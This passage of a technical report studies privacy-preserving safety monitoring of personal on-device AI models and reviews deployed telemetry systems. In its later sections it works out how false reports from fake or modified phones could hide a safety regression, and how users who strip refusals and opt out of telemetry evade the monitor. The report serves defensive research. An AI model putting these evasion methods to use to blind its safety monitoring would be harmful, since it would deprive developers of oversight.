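Groups can also be monitored continuously. Zhang and colleagues propose DP-SUM-CUSUM, which extends the single-stream private detector to $K$ independent streams, such as one for each language. A change hits an unknown subset of the streams, all at the same moment. The collector keeps an ordinary CUSUM score $S_t^k$ for each stream and adds the scores:

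$$U_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}S_t^k.$$

The sum and the threshold $b$ then get the same kinds of noise as in the single-stream detector. Changing one observation affects only one stream's score, by at most Δ, the largest sensitivity of any stream. The noise scale of 2Δ/ε is therefore the same for 100 streams as for one.

The threshold is not the same, because even healthy streams usually have scores slightly above zero and those scores add up. For $b>K+1$, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least

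$$\frac{1}{16}\,e^{hb-(K+1)}\left(\frac{K+1}{b+K+1}\right)^{K+1},\qquad h=\min\left\{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta},\,1\right\},$$

and that the single-stream delay bound still holds with $I_0$ replaced by $I_{\text{tot}}$, which adds up the information per observation from the streams that changed. The first term of that bound is now $b/I_{\text{tot}}$. The table applies the formulas to streams in which the flag rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, at ε = 1. At each step every stream contributes one report, and the required average run length is a million steps. The delays include only the first term of the bound. For rare flags the other terms are far larger, as in the single-stream case, so the figures are useful for comparison and not as forecasts.

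| Streams | Threshold $b$ | Delay in steps if one stream changes | Delay in steps if all change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 46 | 42,000 | 4,200 |
| 100 | 241 | 220,000 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 2,173 | 2.0 million | 2,000 |

Zhang and colleagues also give the delay for a very long required run length γ as log γ/(h·I_tot). This formula does not include the number of streams, so it does not reflect the tenfold longer delay for one bad stream among 100.

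A hundred separate single-stream detectors would do better in that case. They can all run at the same ε because each report enters only one detector. If each detector has an average run length of 100 million steps, to account for there being 100 of them, the first term of the delay is about 26,000 steps. By this comparison, the sum is better only when nine or more of the 100 streams change together.

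The published experiments don't test the hard case, in which only a few streams change. In the simulations, all five streams changed, and the private detector was moderately slower than the version without noise. The real data came from nine household devices, including doorbells, thermostats, cameras and smart plugs, that malware had added to a botnet. Zhang and colleagues reduced 115 traffic measurements per device to five and used earlier recordings to estimate what normal and attack traffic look like. They also capped each observation's influence, which would otherwise be unlimited under bell-curve models. At ε = 1, the noisy sum crossed the threshold shortly after the attack began.

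That result comes from one run of one attack, and the detector already had a model of the attack from earlier examples. A developer watching for an unfamiliar safety failure would have no such examples. The privacy guarantee also protects only a single observation, not a device or user over time. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work both identifying which streams changed and detecting a change in a small subset of many streams.

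### Averaging over unlike users

Phones also differ in how much data they hold, which complicates even an ordinary average. If each phone sends its own failure rate, a user with 1,000 test answers gives a more reliable rate than one with ten, so the best average gives that user more weight. More weight also means more influence, which takes more noise to hide. Cummings and colleagues developed a private average that balances the two:

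1. Estimate the average rate, and how much users differ, from part of the population, using private methods.
2. Give users with more reliable rates more weight, up to a cap.
3. Clip each user's rate to a narrow interval around the estimated average.
4. Add up the weighted rates, with Laplace noise proportional to the largest product of weight and interval width.

Under mild conditions, the variance is within a constant factor of what an ideal private version of the method would achieve with full knowledge of the population.

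The third step reduces the influence of the users a safety monitor most needs to notice. Suppose healthy users' rates average 1% and the method clips every rate above 3% to 3%. If 1% of users jump to 50%, each counts as 3%, and the average rises by 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.49. Cummings and colleagues assume that personal rates cluster tightly, and argue that a general model probably has similar accuracy for the vast majority of users. A regression in a few personal models violates that assumption. Their optimality proof covers average rates between one-third and two-thirds, far from the 1% in the running example. They also assume that the amount of data a user has is unrelated to the user's rate.

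Collecting more data per user doesn't solve the problem. If personal rates average 1% with a standard deviation of one point, the variance of measured rates across users is about 0.0002 after 100 answers each. More answers can't reduce it below 0.0001, the variance of the users' true rates. Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning with User-Level Privacy* that the error due to privacy falls as 1/√m with m samples per user but as 1/n with n users. When users' distributions can differ arbitrarily, extra samples per user bring no improvement. For private tests, as opposed to averages, Canonne and colleagues list differences between users and unequal amounts of data among the open problems.

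### Warning the user instead

Each phone can act on its own model's exact test results, because differential privacy restricts only what other people can learn. If the personal model does much worse than the base model, the phone can warn its owner, return to an earlier adapter or switch the adapter off. This works even when only one user's model is faulty, which no private statistic can reliably reveal.

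If each phone's weekly test has a 1% false-alarm rate, about 10,000 owners in a fleet of a million phones with no regressions will get a false warning each week. To reduce this number, a phone can retest with fresh questions and warn its owner only if the second test also detects a regression. If the two results are independent, false warnings fall to about 100 a week, but a regression that each test catches 90% of the time then triggers a warning in only 81% of weeks.

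When a model fails its safety test, the phone's response must not reveal the failure to the developer without the owner's consent. If a phone downloads a replacement adapter only after a failed test, the developer can tell from the download which user's model has failed. The phone can switch the adapter off or restore an older copy it has kept without downloading anything. It can also offer to send details to the developer, provided the owner decides whether to send them, but the developer can't treat the number of reports received as a count of failures.

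A warning also works only for an owner who wants a safer model. Someone who fine-tuned the refusals away on purpose will dismiss it, and the developer will not find out.

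## What deployed private telemetry systems do and report

Google, Apple, Meta and Anthropic already gather statistics about private behaviour from large numbers of users. Their published accounts cover practical details that theorems don't, such as how many reports a sealed system can handle and whether engineers add the noise correctly. Most of these systems count words, photo subjects or conversation topics, but Google is also applying one to safety classifiers.

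### Google's sealed analytics

Google calls its main system confidential federated analytics. One of its users is Recorder, an app on Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. As Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), the system works like this:

1. The phone picks something to send, such as a transcript, and selects an access policy for it. The policy lists the programs that may process the upload, the ε and δ they must use, and how many published results the upload may enter.
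2. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service that runs in a trusted execution environment. It checks that the service's software and the access policy both appear in a public log, so Google cannot quietly give one phone a different version.
3. The phone encrypts the data and uploads it. Google stores the upload but cannot read it.
4. The key service releases decryption keys only to the programs named in the policy, and only when they run in enclaves of their own.
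5. Inside an enclave, a language model reads one upload and answers a question about it, such as what the topic is. The software resets the model's internal state before the next upload.
6. Another program caps what each upload can contribute, adds up the answers and adds noise. Google receives the noisy totals.

The policy sets the noise but lets developers change the question they put to the language model. A developer could ask about topics one week and dangerous advice the next, and the privacy guarantee would hold even if the question were written to single out one user.

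Reusing old uploads is harder because the key service tracks which uploads each analysis has used, to prevent anyone from rerunning an analysis many times and averaging out the noise. Restarting the service to wipe that record would also destroy the decryption keys. A developer with a follow-up question after an alarm would therefore need new uploads, unless the policy had allowed each upload to be used in several results.

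The privacy guarantee applies to each upload separately. That matches the running example if every phone uploads once a week, but a phone that sent seven uploads at ε = 1 would have a weekly ε of 7. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes Recorder's ε of 1 as "user-level", which agrees with the white paper only if each user contributes one upload. Google plans to fix this by putting an ID inside the encrypted part of each upload, so the enclave can group uploads by user and week before adding noise.

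The system does not yet protect against side channels, which leak information from an enclave without anyone breaking the encryption. Cheu and colleagues list the length of the encrypted data, the timing of the programs and their memory access patterns as side channels. The design also assumes that the chip's manufacturer does not collude with Google.

If an analyst doesn't set a cap on how much one upload may contribute, the system estimates one from a random portion of the uploads, aiming for the 83rd percentile. This could mislead a developer who counts flagged replies, though not one who collects yes-or-no reports. Suppose 95% of the uploads with any flags contain just one. The cap will very probably be one, so an upload with 40 flagged replies will count the same as an upload with one. The developer would see roughly how many uploads had a problem but not how bad the worst were.

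In Recorder, the language model is Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. It sorts transcripts from users who have turned on a data-sharing setting, and the published result is a chart of topics. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* reports that production runs use ordinary processors and handle up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. That is plenty for the running example, since one batch of 100,000 weekly reports at ε = 1 could reveal a rise from 1% to about 1.12% with a perfect classifier.

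An enclave could also run a better judge model than a phone can. Google is adding confidential GPUs to run models with more than 20 billion parameters. Models that large might catch some of the subtle failures that small classifiers miss. However, the conversation itself has to leave the phone, protected by encryption and the enclave, whereas a phone that checks the conversation itself sends only one bit.

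Lagzdin and Ramage suggest using a language model in the enclave to rate the accuracy of Recorder's summaries. Such ratings would be much closer to safety monitoring than topic counts are, because they would measure what the on-device model does. Lagzdin and Ramage give no results and list automatic rating among the analyses that faster hardware will make possible.

### Gboard before and after

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, needs to learn new words that many people type without learning private words that only a few people type. It has done this with local noise and with the sealed system. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) compares the two.

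The older method added noise on each phone, with ε = 10 per device per day. It took weeks to run and often found nothing new in languages with few users. The sealed system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) per device per week.

On paper, the new method protects privacy much better than the old one. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that someone typed a particular word. In the worst case, reading one day's report under the old method could raise that estimate to 99.6%, while reading a week of published results from the new method could raise it to 2.9%. The 99.6% figure applies only if Google looked at individual reports. If it looked only at the results, the old method also gave strong protection.

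The speed-up is weaker evidence because the new system uses a different algorithm and also reaches more devices. Van Overveldt and Ramage don't give the number of phones in either case. Finding unknown words is also much harder than estimating one rate. At ε = 10, randomised response would flip a yes-or-no report only once in about 22,000 times, so the running example would need barely more reports than it would without noise. Gboard's slow searches therefore don't mean that a one-bit monitor with the same privacy budget would be slow.

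The new algorithm publishes a word only if its noisy count passes a threshold. A safety monitor that looked for new types of failure the same way would miss any type that had affected only a few users.

### Safety classifiers on Android

The closest match to safety monitoring is a service that Google announced in May 2026 for Android SafetyCore, a component that helps apps detect unwanted content on the phone. Google wants to know how well SafetyCore's classifiers work without seeing the content that triggered them. According to Gascón and Raykova, aggregate reports let engineers measure the "true positive" rate across many phones, adjust the classifiers' thresholds and ship updates.

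The service adds a layer of cryptography to the enclave:

1. Each phone encrypts its numbers and sends them in one message. Earlier versions of secure aggregation needed phones to stay online for several rounds.
2. The server adds the encrypted messages together without opening them.
3. Small committees of phones hold the hints that help unlock the total, which comes out with privacy noise already added.

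The server does its part of the work inside enclaves, where each phone's raw numbers stay encrypted. If someone broke into an enclave through a side channel, the cryptography would still protect those numbers. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding side channels, so this second layer of protection is worth having.

A weekly safety bit would suit this design well because the server would only have to add up the bits. But the design doesn't allow a language model on the server to read each upload, so the phone must do the classifying.

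The service measures a classifier's true positive rate, or sensitivity, which is narrower than a safety regression in a language model. A phone can't calculate this rate from its own alerts, because the calculation also requires the cases the classifier missed. Gascón and Raykova don't explain where that information comes from. They say only that SafetyCore will evaluate "metadata indicative of the effectiveness of its tools". For a monitor of rare failures, false flags are the bigger worry. In the earlier example, a half-point fall in specificity looked just like a regression, and measuring sensitivity would not reveal that fall.

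It's also unclear how far the work has progressed. The announcement says both that Google is using the service with the SafetyCore team and that SafetyCore "will leverage" it. It doesn't report ε, the number of phones or any results.

### Apple and Meta

Apple has used differential privacy in its device analytics since 2016, at first by adding noise on each device. According to Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, the privacy budget, ε, applies to each "donation", and a device can make many. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) reproduces report files in which emoji counts used ε = 1 and a search for new words used ε = 4. A tutorial, *Local Differential Privacy* (2019), recounts the main criticism that a device could send up to 16 reports a day, bringing the total ε for that day as high as 16.

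Apple later wanted to learn what people photograph at popular places so that the Photos app could choose better cover pictures, but local noise hid all but the strongest patterns. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes the method Apple used instead. Each phone picks one place and one category at random from its photos, such as Central Park and "person", and encodes the pair as a long string of bits. It flips some of the bits, then splits the string into two shares that each look like random noise. Two separate servers each add up one set of shares, and the totals are meaningful only when combined.

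Apple estimated frequencies for 4.5 million pairs of places and categories, using groups of 150,000 devices. This is good evidence that secure aggregation works on ordinary phones at a useful scale. But the privacy guarantee covers one set of totals, and Apple left privacy accounting across several sets to future work. A weekly monitor would need that accounting from the start.

Apple uses noisy polls to learn how people use Apple Intelligence, its set of generative features. Devices that have opted in report whether they have seen a given fragment of a prompt, and Apple can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. To study longer text, Apple creates synthetic emails and sends numerical representations of them to some devices. Each device reports, with noise, which representation is closest to its owner's recent emails. Apple can then test its models on synthetic emails that resemble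 real ones.

A developer could use the same method to build safety test questions that resemble what users ask, without reading any conversations. The developer would not learn how a personal model answers them, because Apple runs its tests on its own copy of a shared model.

The most worrying evidence about any of these systems is an outside audit of Apple's. Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, reverse-engineered the software in two versions of macOS and ran its privacy mechanisms to see whether the outputs matched the promised guarantees. Five of the nine mechanisms they audited violated differential privacy. Those five handled 87% of the data collection in Sonoma 14.2 and 68% in Sequoia 15.6.

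Some of the failures came from how computers store numbers. The proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes noise with unlimited precision, but a computer rounds it. Rounding can make certain outputs possible for one true value and impossible for another, so such an output reveals the true value. Every audited mechanism that used this type of noise failed to meet its advertised guarantee.

Other failures were configuration mistakes. Some secure-aggregation reports had their local noise switched off, so anyone with access to the device's logs could read the records before aggregation. Chourasia and colleagues found leaked iPhone logs on the public internet and could recover visited web domains and emoji use from them. Anyone who obtains a report before encryption can read it if cryptography is its only protection, so the developer of a safety monitor would also have to keep the weekly bit out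 of ordinary logs.

These bugs affect whether users get the privacy they agreed to, but would hardly affect a monitor's ability to detect regressions. Simple randomised response on one bit avoids the rounding problem almost entirely, since it needs only a biased coin. Google publishes the source code of its sealed system, which makes it easier to audit than Apple's was, though the published code can still have bugs.

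Meta's system, Papaya, also processes reports in enclaves. According to Srinivas and colleagues, the analyst sets ε for each query, so no single value describes the whole system. A safety team at Meta could choose its own ε, and an outsider would need to know that value to judge the privacy guarantee.

### Summaries of conversations

Counts only cover what someone chose in advance to measure, whereas Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, looks for patterns nobody specified. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024), a language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and another removes descriptions that still contain private information.

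Clio has no formal privacy guarantee because differential privacy is hard to apply to free text. Tamkin and colleagues instead evaluated Clio empirically. On 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

Anthropic has used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write search-engine spam. It has also used Clio to find cases where existing safety classifiers flagged too much or too little. These findings concern misuse and classifier errors rather than a model that had become less safe.

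In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups run studies through the tool, each on about 250,000 conversations. The sample for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came from just before and just after the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare how people used Claude in the two periods. Researchers could use the same design to compare how often a model misbehaves before and after an update.

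Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers not to use the clusters for strong claims about how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the descriptions tend to overstate problems. If asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one. Published accuracy figures cover topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", which is essentially the yes-or-no report of the running example.

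#### What the summaries leak

Two 2026 papers tested whether such summaries reveal private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on public chats mixed with synthetic medical ones. Their simulated attacker knew only a target's age, gender and one symptom. It planted chats and tried to learn the target's disease from the published summaries.

When the copy used Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% by guessing from the known facts. Weaker models leaked more. In a cautious version of the attack, the attacker answered only when there was clear evidence. This version succeeded for up to 65% of targets with Qwen models, and the answers given were nearly always right.

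Those tests used about 1,000 chats. The cautious attack worked on 2% of targets in a test with 100,000 chats, Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms. Each of those people would have had a diagnosis exposed with near certainty.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because the attacker would have to plant chats without knowing when sampling would happen, and those chats would have to be picked at random and pass human review. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the clusters from the outside studies and could not identify any user. But they worked only from published output, so their audit doesn't test what planted chats could do. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the tool to outsiders gives more people a motive and the inside knowledge to try. (Kairouz also works on Google's competing system.) Neither side has tested the attack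 on the live system. A formal guarantee would make much of this argument unnecessary, because it holds even if an attacker has planted data.

The other paper, *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026), is less informative about real systems. Mehta planted recognisable strings, such as fake email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. Summaries that quoted sample conversations leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained one. After Mehta dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and redacted suspicious strings, nothing leaked. The high leakage rate is unsurprising because the summaries copied text without filtering, whereas Clio instructs its models to leave out private information. The lack of leaks after redaction is also unsurprising, because the redaction rules included patterns for the planted strings. The defence also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to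 32, which would hide some rare problems.

#### Summaries with a formal guarantee

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a differentially private alternative to Clio. It finds the cluster centres with a private algorithm, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and picks each cluster's most common keywords from noisy counts. A language model then writes each cluster's summary from those keywords alone, so it cannot repeat a conversation.

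The summaries lose much of their detail under the privacy guarantee. On a public set of chats, Urania's summaries without noise covered 91% of the topics in the non-private version. Coverage was 72% at the loosest privacy setting and 8% at the strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The budgets for all the steps add up to a total ε of about 17 for the loosest setting and 5 for the strictest, so even the strictest is far looser than the budgets in the running example.

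Language-model judges preferred Urania's private summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, although they gave both kinds very low quality scores. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, report that an attack designed to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data scored an AUC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version, where guessing scores 0.5. The attack was weak against both, so this is only slight evidence that the privacy guarantee helped.

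Urania guarantees privacy for each conversation rather than for each user, and Liu and colleagues tested it only on public data. For safety monitoring, its main drawback is that it loses topics. A new kind of failure starts out as a rare topic, and rare topics are likely to be among the first lost. A developer would do better to look for new failures in conversations that volunteers agree to share, then count each known type across the fleet with private yes-or-no reports.

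### Whether anyone has detected a regression

The table compares the deployed systems whose privacy budgets are public. Its last column gives the bell-curve estimate of how many reports the running example would need if each weekly bit had the listed ε.

| Deployment | Who adds the noise | Unit of privacy | ε | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple emoji counts, 2017 | Each device | One report | 1 | 485,000 |
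| Gboard, older method | Each device | One device for a day | 10 | 6,000 |
| Gboard, sealed system | Enclave | One device for a week | 1.1 | 6,100 |
| Recorder | Enclave | One upload | 1 | 6,200 |

Recorder's batches are about 16 times larger than the running example requires, and Gboard's privacy guarantee already covers a week of a device's data. Google could therefore collect a weekly safety bit with technology it has in production. The remaining engineering work would be to build a way for the phone to detect whether the personal model has behaved unsafely.

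None of these companies' accounts reports a safety regression detected through differentially private telemetry, or gives a measured false-alarm rate, statistical power or detection delay for any kind of change. Google's and Apple's results are lists and charts of what people type, photograph or record. These results show that the totals are useful, but not how often an alarm based on them would be right.

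Measuring a detection rate would require a deliberate trial. A developer could install weakened adapters on a known share of test phones, run the normal reporting system and count how often it raised an alarm, then repeat the trial with healthy adapters to count false alarms. The systems above could support such a trial today, but their published accounts don't describe one.

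## Users who do not report and users who report falsely

The calculations so far assume that either every phone reports or the phones that report are a random sample of the fleet. They also assume that every report is genuine, and neither assumption holds in real fleets.

### When the affected users are missing

If 30% of phones fail to report for reasons unrelated to safety, the developer has 30% fewer reports, which does little harm. But a regression can be hidden completely if the users it affects are the ones who don't report. In an earlier example, severe regressions in 10,000 of a million models raised the fleet's flag rate from 1% to 1.49%. Suppose those 10,000 users, only 1% of the fleet, have opted out of reporting. The developer then receives 990,000 reports with about 9,900 flags, a rate of 1%, the same as before the regressions.

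Someone who deliberately fine-tunes refusals away has a good reason to switch telemetry off too, so these users are likely to be missing from the reports. Smaller differences in reporting also bias the estimate. If users with a flag are a third less likely to report than users without one, a true rate of 1.5% looks like 1%, however many reports arrive.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, give a striking example of how little a large sample helps. They compared surveys about Covid vaccination with official counts. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. Their formula for the error is exact:

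$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the population, $n$ is the number of people who respond, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ is the correlation between responding and giving a particular answer. The error depends on the share of the population that responds rather than the number, so doubling the fleet doesn't reduce it if the same share reports and ρ stays the same. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. By the same reasoning, a half-point error in the running example makes a million reports no more accurate than about 590 random ones. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) similarly found that a survey of about 25,000 people in India was less accurate than one of about 2,700.

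A monitor detects changes, so a constant bias is less harmful. If users with a flag are always a third less likely to report, a rise in the true rate from 1% to 1.5% appears as a rise from 0.67% to 1%. A developer who knows the fleet's usual measured rate can still detect this rise, but needs about 9,000 exact reports instead of 6,000.

Bradley and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the surveys' errors grew over several months. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to their paper, argues that a growing ρ doesn't prove that the sampling got worse, and that no single number shows whether a survey can track trends. The example supports the reply, because the error grows from 0.33 to 0.5 points and ρ grows too, although nobody has become less willing to report. But willingness could change just as the models get worse, for instance if news stories about an unsafe assistant prompt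 its most worried users to opt out.

### Who agrees to report

In some studies, the behaviour being measured affected who took part. Chen, Hartmann and West (2022), in *Differentially Private Propensity Scores for Bias Correction*, cite a study of sick leave in which employees who took less leave were more likely to participate. They also expect a browser developer that relies on volunteers to underestimate the use of private browsing, because people who refuse telemetry tend to care more about privacy. People who discuss sensitive subjects with a personal model could be underrepresented for the same reason.

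Evidence from software telemetry is more reassuring but narrow. Fewer than 3% of the people Mozilla asked agreed to share performance data from test versions of Firefox. Almost every installation also sent its start-up time in a routine message, so Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) could compare the volunteers with nearly all users. It found no detectable difference in start-up time, although the margin of error was wide enough to hide a gap of several percent. Start-up time also has little to do with privacy. A developer could run the same check on anything it already knows about every phone, such as the language or model version, but a match wouldn't prove that the safety reports are representative.

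Default settings strongly affect who reports. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that tracked their purchases, then offered to swap it for the other kind. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it. Only 9.7% of those who started with the tracked card swapped it for the anonymous one.

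Firefox shows a similar gap. Mozilla's *Program Management/Programs/Telemetry/Improve Opt-in* describes a plan to turn telemetry on by default in the two earliest test versions, where about 2% of users had opted in. A count in Mozilla's bug tracker shows telemetry enabled on 88% of installations of the nightly test version but only 6% of installations of the later beta version. Turning reporting on by default would give a safety monitor a much better sample, but the sample would include people who never noticed the setting and so hardly consented.

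Willing users can still distort the data. Mozilla's *Analysis Gotchas*, a guide for its analysts, lists several ways:

- Most detailed measurements come only from people who install test versions. Mozilla's opt-in plan assumed that such users are more technically skilled than average.
- Some installations report more often than others. In one beta version, browsers set as the default sent 63% of the messages but made up only about 46% of installations. Limiting each phone to one report a week avoids this.
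- Reports can arrive late. In 2023, Firefox for Android recorded page-load events for almost two months without sending them, and the backlog then arrived as a spike. A safety monitor should therefore look at the share of reports with a flag, since a backlog can raise the number of flags without any regression.

The one-message secure aggregation that Gascón and Raykova describe should reduce gaps from poor connections.

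### Correcting for missing users

Chen and colleagues propose a private correction for cases where some users share their data fully and others will share only a noisy value:

1. The developer sorts the fully shared data into clusters, such as types of conversation.
2. It sends the clustering model to the other users' devices.
3. Each device works out which cluster its own data probably belongs to and reports one cluster, chosen with enough randomness for local privacy.
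4. The developer gives more weight to volunteers from clusters that are underrepresented among them.

The developer can then run unlimited analyses on the reweighted data without using more of the privacy budget. The method assumes that the two groups differ only in how common each cluster is. If volunteers and refusers ask similar questions but the refusers' models are less safe, reweighting will not reveal the difference in safety. A developer who can get one noisy value from each refuser would do better to ask for the safety bit itself. Neither approach covers people who share nothing, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

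A developer can also assume the worst about the missing users. If 1% of users don't report and the rest have a flag rate of 1%, the fleet's true rate lies between 0.99%, if no missing user has a flag, and 1.99%, if they all do. Ruling out a rise to 1.5% this way requires reports from about 99.5% of users.

Outside information can narrow such bounds. Xu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove*, compare two product recommendation systems when some users' purchases can't be linked to the recommendations they saw. The shop still knows its total sales of each item. If three of the unlinked users bought an item, at most three of them can be counted as buyers, which limits how well either system could have done. The bounds hold whatever the reason for the missing links, but they were often too wide to show which system was better. Exact totals settled 14 of 168 comparisons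 between personalised systems in a group of about 20,000 users, and none of 81 in a group of about 100,000. Differentially private totals for individual items settled none in either group. A developer monitoring safety would usually be worse off, because it has no equivalent of sales totals for the failures on phones that don't report.

### Why local noise makes lying more effective

Some reports are false. A user may have modified the app, or a program may be imitating thousands of phones. An attacker who wants to embarrass the developer would send 1s, and one who distributes adapters that remove refusals would send 0s.

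Lies affect any survey, but Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that they do much more damage under local privacy. With randomised response, each honest report says little about the true bit, so the collector has to magnify the differences between reports to recover the flag rate. This multiplies the gap between a reported 1 and a reported 0 by

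$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},$$

which is about 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, each reported 1 counts as 10.5 flags and each reported 0 as −9.5. For honest phones, these numbers average out to the true rate. A fake phone skips the random flip and sends the same value every time, so its reports keep their full magnified effect.

The table shows what share of the fleet an attacker must control in the running example.

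| Attacker's goal | Central privacy | Local, ε = 1 | Local, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a healthy 1% look like 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Make a regressed 1.5% look like 1% | 33% | 0.8% | 0.05% |

Hiding a regression is hard under central privacy because nearly all honest reports are already 0. A phone that always sends 0 removes a flag only in the 1.5% of cases where it would have sent one, so the attacker must control a third of the fleet. Under local privacy at ε = 0.1, each fake 0 cancels 9.5 flags, so about 525 phones in a million are enough.

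Better statistics can't solve the problem of false reports. Every locally private way of reporting one bit reduces to randomised response, so an attack on randomised response works against all of them. Cheu and colleagues analyse an attack in which $m$ randomly chosen phones out of $n$ all send 1. They prove that no analysis can reliably distinguish this attack from a real rise of order $m/(\varepsilon n)$, even ignoring sampling error. The estimate becomes useless once the share of phones sending false reports approaches $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, false reports from 5% of phones can push a measured rate of 1% above 50%.

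Reports with $d$ categories are even more vulnerable to false reports, by a factor of about √d with the best methods. Sending a separate noisy bit for every category increases the possible error by roughly another factor of √d.

The shares in the table describe changes in the measured rate, but a false alarm also depends on the threshold. In a fleet of a million phones with a trusted collector, the most sensitive test detects about 360 extra flags, so about 360 fake phones would usually trigger it. The equivalent local test at ε = 1 takes about 2,200 fake phones to trigger, because its noise hides small attacks as well as small regressions. A developer with a trusted collector can raise the threshold to 1.25%. An attacker would then need about 2,500 fake phones, and the test would still detect a real rise to 1.5% almost every time.

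Shuffling falls between the two. At ε = 1 with 12,700 reports, faking the half-point rise takes about 0.5% of phones, the same as under central privacy, but hiding such a rise takes about 18%.

### Defences against false reports

Magnification disappears if a trusted system, rather than the phones, adds the noise. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* uses this approach, so attackers can lie only about their true values. Cheu and colleagues likewise recommend cryptographic methods that imitate a trusted collector.

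Cryptography gives users another way to report falsely, because a server that can't read individual reports won't detect a phone that sends 5,000 instead of 0 or 1. A range proof prevents this by showing that a hidden value lies within the permitted range. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a system in which each device splits its value between two servers, which check the proof together. Its example is a survey of people's heights that accepts values from 80 to 250 cm. According to the draft, the check shows that a measurement is valid, "not that it is true". An attacker therefore can't claim to be 400 cm tall but can submit many false heights within the range.

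Range proofs are also hard to combine with noise split among the phones, because a phone's share of the noise can push an honest report outside the range. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that each server add its own noise, so that privacy holds even if one server is dishonest. If both servers add the full amount, the noise variance doubles, and the running example needs about 17,800 reports at ε = 0.1 instead of 13,700.

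Caps on each contribution have much the same effect as range proofs. Google's sealed system uses them for privacy, but they also limit the damage from any one upload. The weekly bit is already capped at one flag. Neither method limits how many fake phones an attacker can create.

To limit false reports, the collector needs to check that each report comes from a real device and limit how often each device reports. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest user accounts, identities built into hardware, or tokens that a phone attaches to its report. They note that a widely used app without logins has no obvious way to do this. Because identity checks also threaten anonymity, Geoghegan and colleagues propose that a separate proxy check each device and remove identifying details before forwarding the report.

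With device attestation, a phone's hardware certifies what software the phone is running. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation to ensure that devices add their noise correctly. Google's system instead uses attestation to prove to phones what software the server is running. A phone that passes attestation can still send misleading reports if its owner gives the model prompts chosen to produce flags. Attestation also excludes phones with modified software, including some whose owners removed the safety training on purpose. Any false reports from these phones become missing reports, and the measured rate can again be too low.

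Filtering out fake reports afterwards is unreliable. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* tested a detector that was given the number of fake users in advance, and the detector still missed some fake users and flagged some honest ones. Filtering is even harder with one bit per phone, because a fake 1 is identical to an honest 1.

### How fake devices expose real users

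A collector can create fake devices to learn about one user. Suppose it adds up 10,000 reports with secure aggregation, and 9,999 come from fake devices it controls. It knows what they sent, so it can subtract their total and read the one real user's bit. A minimum batch size doesn't help, because the fake devices count towards it. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) applies this attack to systems that train a shared model. The fake devices contribute only zeros, so the total contains only the target's data.

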